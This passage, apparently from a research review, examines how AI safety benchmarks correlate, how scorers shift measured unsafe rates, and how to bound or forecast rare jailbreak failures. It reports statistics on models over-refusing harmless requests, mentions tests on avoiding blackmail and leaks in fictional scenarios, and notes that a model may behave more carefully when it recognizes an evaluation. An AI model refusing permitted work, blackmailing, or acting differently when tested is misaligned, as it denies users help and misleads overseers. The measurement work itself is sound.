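Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so either benchmark accounts for 79% of the variation in the other. Few SORRY-Bench prompts are copies of earlier ones, so shared text is unlikely to be the main reason for the correlation. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.77 and −0.67, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. These three correlations give an effective dimension of about 1.35. A tester who has run HarmBench therefore learns little more from the other two about how a varied group of models ranks.

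The refusal factor was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65). A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations poorly. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which applied the same kind of analysis to 156 models on ten tests of ability, reports one factor that explained 75% of the variance.

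The evidence for exactly three safety factors is weaker. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and whether the third was worth adding depended on the criterion. One standard index of fit passed its usual threshold only with three factors, while another never reached its threshold. Parallel analysis, which compares the factors with those found in random data, supported three factors in one version and two in another. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models directly to the responses to all the prompts, the two-factor model had the best BIC. They conclude that at least two abilities are well established.

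The truthfulness and contextual-harm factors also depend on two benchmarks each, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.58. With so few benchmarks, either factor could easily change if another were added.

### Do the factors reflect prompts or scorers?

The scorers listed in the table may also explain the three factors. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a language model as the scorer, both on the contextual-harm factor use string matching, and the remaining two use other automatic scorers. This explanation is an inference from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list of scorers, and they don't test it.

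Eight benchmarks can be split into groups of four, two and two in 210 ways, and only one matches the types of scorer exactly. But 1 in 210 understates the chance of coincidence, because the match depends on counting a classifier and a text-similarity model as one type, a choice made after seeing the factors. Developers also choose scorers to suit a benchmark's subject, so benchmarks with similar prompts would tend to have similar scorers anyway.

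The placement of AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer is stronger evidence. Both test refusal of harmful requests, but neither grouped with the other refusal benchmarks, and both use a different kind of scorer from those benchmarks. String matching could link AdvBench to Health-ORSC if some models refuse without using the stock phrases, because those models would lose points on both. But AdvBench has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained models on it or on similar prompts, which could make its ranking of models unusual under any scorer.

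Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, while sharing a subject raised it by 0.138. The three formats were multiple choice, free text checked against a set answer, and free text scored by a language model. A multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the free-text refusal benchmarks.

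Their comparison can't fully separate format from subject either. Apart from the SG-Bench test, the refusal benchmarks used language models to score replies, while the reasoning benchmarks checked replies against set answers. A difference between refusal and reasoning could therefore look like an effect of format.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, kept the questions the same but changed the answer format from multiple choice to free text. The measured safety score rose by 4.8 percentage points on a bias test and 19.6 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scorer also changed, so the increase could come from either change.

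The most direct evidence on scorers comes from Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and paired each set of prompts with each benchmark's scorer, making 25 combinations. All five scorers labeled the same replies from 13 open models. The choice of scorer had a large effect on the results for one set of prompts, ForbiddenQuestions.

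| Scorer applied to the ForbiddenQuestions replies | Share labeled unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts nearly any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details. Across the study, changing the scorer while keeping the same prompts produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in the unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison "suggestive".

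A different choice of benchmarks might reverse that result. All five prompt sets draw on company policies, so they may vary less than safety prompts in general. The study also doesn't show whether a scorer's language model, instructions or threshold matters most.

The scorer effect is a serious problem for anyone estimating a failure rate, whatever its exact size. Its effect on rankings is less clear, because a scorer that adds ten points to every model's rate leaves the order unchanged. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore also compared rankings, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated the models. In every combination of prompts and scorer, Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models, and two models with their refusal training deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were much less stable. One model adapted for finance moved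 across nine of the 13 places, depending on the combination.

A similar crossed design could test the explanation for the three factors. The researchers already have the roughly 177,000 replies to AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, so they could have a language model relabel them. Both benchmarks should move to the refusal factor if the scorers caused the grouping, and stay apart from it if the prompts did. The researchers could also run the reverse test by applying string matching to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which should move toward AdvBench and Health-ORSC if the scorers matter most.

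Such a design can't apply every scorer to every prompt. TruthfulQA's scorer compares replies with reference answers, which requests for harmful help don't have, and a harm scorer doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Reusing replies would also make the results for a benchmark look more alike, because a model's chance slip on one prompt would appear under every scorer. Collecting new replies for each scorer would avoid this but would require more model runs.

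### How far do safety benchmarks agree?

The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench isn't typical. Desai and colleagues sorted safety benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or privacy. Within refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. They note that low correlations don't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a term like "bias" can cover several behaviors.

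They also tested whether two separate abilities predicted models' responses to a pair of benchmarks better than one shared ability did. Using separate abilities raised the AUC, the measure of prediction used earlier, by 0.012 for pairs of ability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety tests with the same label. The gain was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. But their shared-ability model can't represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions, so refusal and over-refusal may still be two ends of one scale, as the factor analysis suggests.

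Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell correlated the models' rankings on the same harm category across different benchmarks, then on different categories within the same benchmark. If a category has the same meaning across benchmarks, the first correlation should be higher.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
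|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

With 13 models, the small differences in the first three rows mean little, but the gaps in the last three are much larger. A model's privacy ranking on one benchmark poorly predicts its ranking on another, so a tester can't treat two privacy benchmarks as interchangeable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers disagreed most on borderline replies, such as when a model explains, without giving instructions, how data breaches expose personal information.

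Generalizability theory, another method from psychometrics, asks how far an average over several tests reflects consistent differences between the models. In a simple version with B benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_mix/B).

V_model is the variance between models that holds across benchmarks. V_mix is the variance from noise and from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. G is close to 1 if the average separates the models reliably and 0 if they don't differ consistently.

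Gringras tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy and obtained a G of 0.251. Under the simple formula, V_mix would be about 12 times V_model, and raising G to 0.8 would take about 48 similar benchmarks. This translation is rough because the study also varied the scaffold, the software that passes questions to the model and combines its replies.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so six models are too few to tell whether the average is useless or quite reliable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe Gringras's result as near-zero generalizability, but the October 2026 version doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Gringras concludes only that a single composite score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model.

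Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how misleading results from a small group of models can be. They audited benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work, InjecAgent whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks.

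Across seven models, accuracy on R-Judge's safe records had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, roughly what we would expect if the two scores were unrelated. Eighteen models are still too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Removing each developer's models in turn gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39.

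The agent benchmarks still ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first for safety on AgentHarm and last for recognizing safe records on R-Judge. One possible reason is that AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

### Do safety scores just track general capability?

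A safety benchmark adds little to a ranking if it mostly measures how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this by combining each model's results on tests of general ability into a single capability score, which captured most of the variation between models, and correlating it with safety scores. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper. Ren and colleagues argue that developers can pass off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and that safety research should favor measures less tied to scale.

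The relationship looks less uniform in the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues. They correlated several safety measures with either MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or a composite of MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Safety measure | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | MMLU | 20 | 0.71 |
| R-Judge, safe records recognized | MMLU | 20 | 0.16 |
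| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Composite | 21 | −0.44 |
| Same scenarios, larger group | Composite | 40 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Composite | 21 | 0.08 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, larger group | Composite | 41 | 0.34 |

The two R-Judge rows use the same replies. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly. More capable models were apparently better at spotting the unsafe records. R-Judge's main metric, F1, is an even worse measure of judgment because it gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records. A program that called every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

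The correlations also changed with the group of models. The correlation between recognizing safe records and MMLU was 0.85 in the first nine models and 0.16 in 20. The changes in the last four rows were small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that the relationship differs between older and newer models.

Desai and colleagues likewise found that the relationship depends on the benchmark. Scores on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. On privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks, by contrast, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores.

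A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure safety, since recognizing a dangerous situation may require good reasoning. To find out what the benchmark adds, testers should compare models of similar capability. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they appear to share something beyond general knowledge. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the adjustment didn't account for skill at using tools.

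### What averaging does to a composite score

Averaging benchmarks gives the most weight to whatever the suite measures most often. Suppose a suite has one truthfulness benchmark and two refusal benchmarks, all scaled to the same spread. The refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and not at all with the truthfulness benchmark. The average will then correlate at 0.87 with each refusal benchmark and 0.46 with the truthfulness benchmark. Adding two more refusal benchmarks of the same kind lowers the average's correlation with truthfulness to 0.25, although they provide hardly any new information.

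Merging near-duplicate tests can noticeably change a ranking. Navasardyan and Davtyan found two pairs of near-duplicates among their 12 tests and replaced each pair with its average. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places in the overall ranking, and one rose nine places. They point out that merging the pairs doesn't reveal the correct ranking, because choosing how to weight the tests is still a judgment about what matters.

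Negatively correlated benchmarks cause a different problem. The table combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in three ways, using the correlations from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and abilities scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how well 25 adaptively chosen prompts reproduced the composite's ranking in their study.

| Composite | Standard deviation | Correlation with the two refusal benchmarks | Correlation with OR-Bench-Hard | Rank agreement with 25 prompts |
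|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.46 | 0.81 and 0.89 | −0.32 | 0.79 |
| Equal average, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.92 | 0.92 and 0.96 | −0.88 | 0.96 |
| Half refusal, half OR-Bench-Hard | 0.36 | 0.25 and 0.39 | 0.39 | Not tested |

Answering harmless requests raises a model's score in the equally weighted average, but the models that answer the most of them tend to rank lower overall because the two refusal benchmarks outweigh the one that penalizes needless refusals.

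Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score means that stricter models score higher on all three benchmarks. Differences between models then add up instead of canceling out, so a short test can rank them more reliably. But the composite then measures strictness, and a model that refused every request would rank first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend checking that a composite combines compatible abilities before trying to shorten it. That advice makes sense for measuring a single ability, but a composite that is easy to reproduce with a short test is not necessarily the one a buyer needs.

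A buyer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones has good reason to average the scores for the two, even though models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. Desai and colleagues make a similar point with the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that don't need to correlate. The half-and-half composite in the table weights both aims equally, but it separates models the least. If noise per prompt is similar, ranking models on it as reliably as on the strictness composite would take about seven times as many prompts. Reporting refusal and over-refusal separately avoids choosing weights, and each score needs far fewer prompts.

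## What is a prompt worth if almost every model refuses it?

Prompts that every model refuses don't help with ranking models, so methods that shorten benchmarks for that purpose discard them. When the goal is to estimate a failure rate, these refusals are evidence of safety, though weak evidence if failures are rare. When the goal is to find failures, a single refusal from each model doesn't show that the prompt can never succeed.

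### Why ranking methods drop these prompts

Unanimous prompts don't help rank models, and their difficulty is also hard to estimate. When a prompt's column contains only ones, lowering the prompt's estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so without regularization the estimate decreases toward minus infinity.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a prompt zero-variance if every model refuses it or every model fails it. Zero-variance prompts and prompts with no usable answers together made up less than 4% of their collection. Removing them left all 520 prompts in AdvBench and 438 of 440 in SORRY-Bench. The share was probably this low because the pool of models was so large and varied. Among up to 192 models, some with only about a billion parameters, at least one usually gets an unsafe label. A developer comparing ten recent models would probably find many more unanimous refusals.

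Spagliardi and colleagues use a slightly broader rule. They discard a prompt when f(1 − f) is 0.01 or less, where f is the share of models that fail it. With their pools of at most 82 models, this removes only prompts that every model passed or every model failed. With 192 models, it would also remove any prompt that exactly one model failed. If that prompt asked for a nerve agent recipe and the model supplied one, the rule would delete the most important result in the matrix.

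The potential savings are greatest when scores bunch near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, compared with 19 on HarmBench and none on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or WMDP. Developers hope to reach the ceiling, but they then need to know how much confidence the refusals justify.

### One refusal is one draw

A safe label in a response matrix usually records a single reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeating a request. It sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models and compared one reply to each request at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1, where the model picks words at random according to their probabilities.

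| Model | Requests with an unsafe reply, one try | Requests with at least one unsafe reply, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when judged on a single reply but differ by ten points after 10,000 replies. Prompts or models that look identical in a response matrix can therefore carry different risks.

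Scorer errors could account for part of the last column. If a scorer wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 at random, 63% of perfectly safe requests would look unsafe at least once. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that such random errors affect at most about 2 in 100,000 of its replies, but the scorer may err more often on other models.

They also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's chance of an unsafe reply at just under one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording. But a tester who discarded that rewording as a near-copy of a prompt Phi-4 practically always refuses would have missed a failure that occurs about once in five tries.

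### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model refuses all n prompts in a test, and the prompts are independent random draws from the population of requests that the tester cares about. A model with a true failure rate of p would get this clean result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is approximately

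3/n.

If a model fails on none of n prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 0.57%, or one in 174, after 520 prompts with no failures, and 0.14% after 2,100.

The rule also applies to each column of the response matrix. If 192 unrelated models all refuse a prompt, as many as 1.5% of similar models could answer it. Real models share training data and methods, so the limit for them is higher, and a model trained in a new way may not resemble the old ones. A tester who drops 100 prompts that every tested model refused therefore can't assume that the next model would refuse them all.

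An upper limit doesn't tell the tester how far to change an existing belief. Kaur calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two possible failure rates. For a higher rate p₁ and a lower rate p₀, a clean result has the ratio

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur expresses the ratio in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favor of one of the two rates. For 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or 0.073, which is 3.8 bits in favor of the lower rate. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 7% probability. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result gives only 0.38 bits, and the higher rate still has a 44% probability.

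| Failure rates compared | Clean result | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

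Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker when it is below. In the first two rows, though, both results favor the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five of the 520 prompts, so just one failure also suggests that the rate is lower.

In the last row, one failure provides about 25 times as much evidence as a clean result. As failures become rarer, the information from a clean result approaches zero, because both kinds of model would almost certainly produce one. The information from a failure approaches 1 bit, because a failure is always about twice as likely under the higher rate.

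The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that a model is equally likely to have a given failure rate or half that rate. Kaur shows that a clean result must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 independent prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

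### The same calculation without duplicates

Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, in which Golchin and Wetter found only 207 groups at a similarity threshold of 0.90. Kaur warns that related prompts weaken a clean result but does not adjust the example's figures to account for them. If prompts in the same group always get the same reply and different groups behave independently, the effective number of prompts is 207.

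| | 520 independent prompts | 207 independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 0.57% | 1.4% |
| Evidence between 1% and 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Evidence between 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Chance that a model with a 1% rate gets a clean result | 0.5% | 12.5% |

The correction reduces what a tester can claim. Kaur calculates that, for a 1% rate, shifting the odds by a factor of two takes 138 prompts, shifting them by a factor of ten takes 458, and keeping the chance in the last row below 5% takes 299. AdvBench has enough prompts for all three, but its 207 effective prompts are enough only for the factor of two.

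If near-copies sometimes get different replies, the strength of the evidence is somewhere between the two columns. It could also be weaker than the second column indicates, because prompts in different groups may still be related. For example, all AdvBench prompts are commands, so a model that refuses most harmful commands would do well across all the groups.

Neither column applies to requests unlike those in the collection. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

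### Prompts that separate safe from unsafe models

More prompts of the same kind are an expensive way to strengthen a clean result. A better way is to use prompts to which safe and unsafe models respond very differently. Let q₁ be the chance that a prompt draws an unsafe reply from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. Each refusal then provides

|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits.

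If unsafe models answer a prompt 1% of the time and safe models answer it 0.5% of the time, a refusal provides 0.007 bits of evidence that a model is safe. If unsafe models answer half the time and safe models 1% of the time, a refusal provides 0.99 bits, the same as refusals of 136 prompts of the first kind.

The gap between an attack's success rates against unsafe and safe models matters more than a high success rate. If an attack succeeds against 90% of both, its failure against a new model doesn't indicate whether that model is safe. Kaur applies the formula to whole attack campaigns, using invented rates. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides 3.2 bits of evidence when it fails. If a benchmark's prompts had rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, about 4,400 of them would have to fail to provide as much evidence. The campaign counts as one trial even if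 the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability or behavior. A control can also show which unanimous refusals are informative. Suppose a tester sends the nerve-agent prompt to a capable model whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed. If that model supplies a recipe, the prompt can expose an unsafe model, even though every ordinary model refuses it and the response matrix gives no sign that it distinguishes between models. If the control refuses too, or produces chemical nonsense, the tester has no evidence that the prompt can expose anything.

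Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report their tests' success rates against them. Those rates would also overstate how well a test exposes the model being tested if that model recognizes the evaluation and behaves more carefully than usual.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

A tester searching for failures also needs to know how likely more testing is to reveal a new type of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is calculated from the number of types seen exactly once so far.

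Suppose a tester samples 1,000 conversations at random from a model's real use, finds 40 failures and sorts them into ten types. Five types account for 35 of the failures, and the other five appear once each. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 5/40, or 12.5%. The chance that the next conversation contains a new type of failure is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

If we set aside one of the 40 failures at random, the chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 39 is exactly 5/40. The estimate works by treating the next failure as if it were the one set aside.

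The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a standard guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error after N independent samples is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √[ln(4/γ)/N].

With 1,000 conversations, the guaranteed bound on the error is 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is useless for an estimate of 0.5%. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 260,000 conversations. These bounds cover the worst case, so typical errors are smaller.

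If a test finds no failures, no type of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is clearly too optimistic. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem for ordinary software, where testing programs generate huge numbers of random inputs to look for bugs. The tester classifies all behavior, harmless or not, for example by the path each input takes through the program. If any bug would appear as a new type of behavior, the chance of seeing a new type is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. A red team could classify safe replies in the same way, although deciding whether two replies belong to the same type is harder than comparing program paths.

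Testers often check the results as they go and stop when the estimate looks low enough. This makes the final estimate too optimistic, because the tester is more likely to stop on a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. They used a language model to identify and describe the failures, and grouped the descriptions into 538 types.

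At the start, each session had about a 15% chance of showing a new type of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance had fallen below 10%. Li and colleagues also tried an automated labeler with occasional checks against the correct labels. This cut the correct labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

The estimated chance of finding a new type of failure depends on how finely the tester divides failures into types. It never falls if every failure counts as its own type, and it drops to zero after the first failure if they all count as one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include situations that a dataset covers too thinly as well as those it misses, so the result depends less on a single observation.

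All these methods assume random sampling. Red-teaming collections break that assumption, which can make the estimated chance of finding a new type of failure too low or too high. If a collection repeats its bomb requests 24 times, the same failure will keep appearing, which makes new types look unlikely. Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If the tester in the example kept only one failure of each type, all ten types would appear exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next failure is new would jump from 12.5% to 100%. The tester should therefore calculate the estimate from the original random sample, before removing any repeats.

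Li and colleagues' method can correct for uneven sampling. If testers try weapons requests ten times as often as users make them, each new weapons failure counts as one tenth of a failure. But testers must know how often users make each kind of request, which is difficult for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Böhme's estimates became more accurate over time even when the testing program deliberately built on its earlier discoveries, but that evidence comes from six pieces of ordinary software.

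None of these estimates accounts for how bad a new failure might be. Li and colleagues point out that sampling can't put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A tester can learn more from a prompt by estimating how often it makes the model fail than by recording one refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use estimated failure probabilities to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test. They found that the risk of the most dangerous prompts rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. On a graph of log(−log Q(n)) against log n, the most dangerous prompts fall roughly on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest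 probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. As the number of prompts rises tenfold, −log₁₀ of the failure probability falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60, even though the model might have refused every prompt in the original test.

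Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is much faster than generating and scoring many replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

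Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts of the most dangerous prompt's risk were off by no more than a factor of 10. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

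In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers generated full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term from the harmful instructions. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries were right 75% of the time.

Generating enough replies to measure a rare failure is slow. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 tries, a tester who collects 500 replies has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Angell and colleagues developed a sampling method that can estimate probabilities this small from 500 replies, but it requires access to the model's weights. They used it to estimate the risk of all 7,725 rewordings of their 309 requests, then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. The result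 therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests, but the study didn't test forecasts about new requests.

Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, and their deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. They warn that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and that users may find new uses for it.

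*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to make testing more like real use. It uses past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then compares the forecasts with what happened after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. The study used only conversations without file attachments, from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data.

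Even a sample that large can miss rare failures. If a particular failure never appeared in 1.3 million independent conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at 2.3 per million. A service with a billion conversations a day could still produce up to about 2,300 such failures in that time.

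## How should a limited evaluation budget be spent?

A tester with a fixed budget can spend it on more prompts, more replies to the same prompts, better scoring, or a calibration that shortens later tests. The best mix depends on how much of the budget each option uses and on whether the tester wants to estimate a failure rate, rank models or find failures.

### What a test costs

Writing and vetting a prompt is a one-time cost because testers can reuse the prompt on every later model, but generating and scoring replies costs money for each model. Human reviewers usually check only a sample of the scorer's labels. Calibration requires replies from many models, and testers have to repeat it as models change.

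Vetting prompts can take more replies than the test itself. Maple and colleagues report results for 11 attacks on 264 prompts with eight models, a total of 23,232 replies. Suppose a tester screened 6,000 candidates on eight systems to find 264 prompts. The screening would take 48,000 replies, or about 182 for each prompt kept.

Testing agents takes far more computation per attempt than testing single replies. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how far a model can get through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run and usually averages ten runs per model, or up to a billion tokens in total. A test of 1,000 single replies at 500 tokens each uses half a million tokens, so one agent run at the limit uses as many tokens as 200 such tests.

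In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a full set of nine agent benchmarks at more than $47,000. They estimate that a more even spread of tasks would rank the models about as reliably for $19,000.

### When does calibration pay for itself?

For Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues used a matrix of 77 models and 1,000 prompts, which required 77,000 responses. Their adaptive test then needed 51 prompts per model to reach a rank agreement of 0.91. It saves 949 responses per later model compared with a full run, so the total saving exceeds the 77,000 calibration responses at the 82nd later model (77,000/949 ≈ 81.1). If the calibration responses already exist, there is a net saving from the first later model.

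For M calibration models, N prompts and a short test of k prompts, the break-even point is

M / (1 − k/N).

The break-even point can't be lower than the number of calibration models, however short the new test is, unless those models are cheaper to run than the later ones. A longer benchmark doesn't lower it, because the saving per model and the cost of calibration rise in proportion. Expensive scoring doesn't lower it either, because the calibration replies need scoring too. If a reply from a later model costs ten times as much as one from a calibration model, nine later models are enough to break even.

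For most testers, though, a random sample is a better comparison than a full run, because it also saves money and needs no calibration. On Anthropic Red Team, 260 random prompts gave an agreement of 0.96, so at most 260 would be needed to match the adaptive test's 0.91. The adaptive test therefore saves at most 209 prompts per model, and it would have to be used on at least 369 models to make up for the prompts used in calibration. On AIR-Bench, where 38 random prompts did better than six adaptive ones, it would have to be used on more than 14,000 models. Few testers will evaluate that many models before the calibration goes out of date, so building a matrix only to shorten later tests rarely makes sense.

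Existing responses affect how a budget should be spent, but only if they can be combined. Different laboratories often run different prompts, so the combined data has many gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) tried to predict scores from such incomplete data, using 45 models and 16 tasks. The data did not determine the IRT estimates well, and a combination of several prediction methods was more accurate at every budget.

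Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a full run for one-off evaluations and for benchmarks with few prompts. A full run also makes sense when the tester is looking for failures or wants the responses for a future matrix. A random sample is the better choice for a large new collection or for estimating a failure rate, because it requires no assumptions about how prompts behave.

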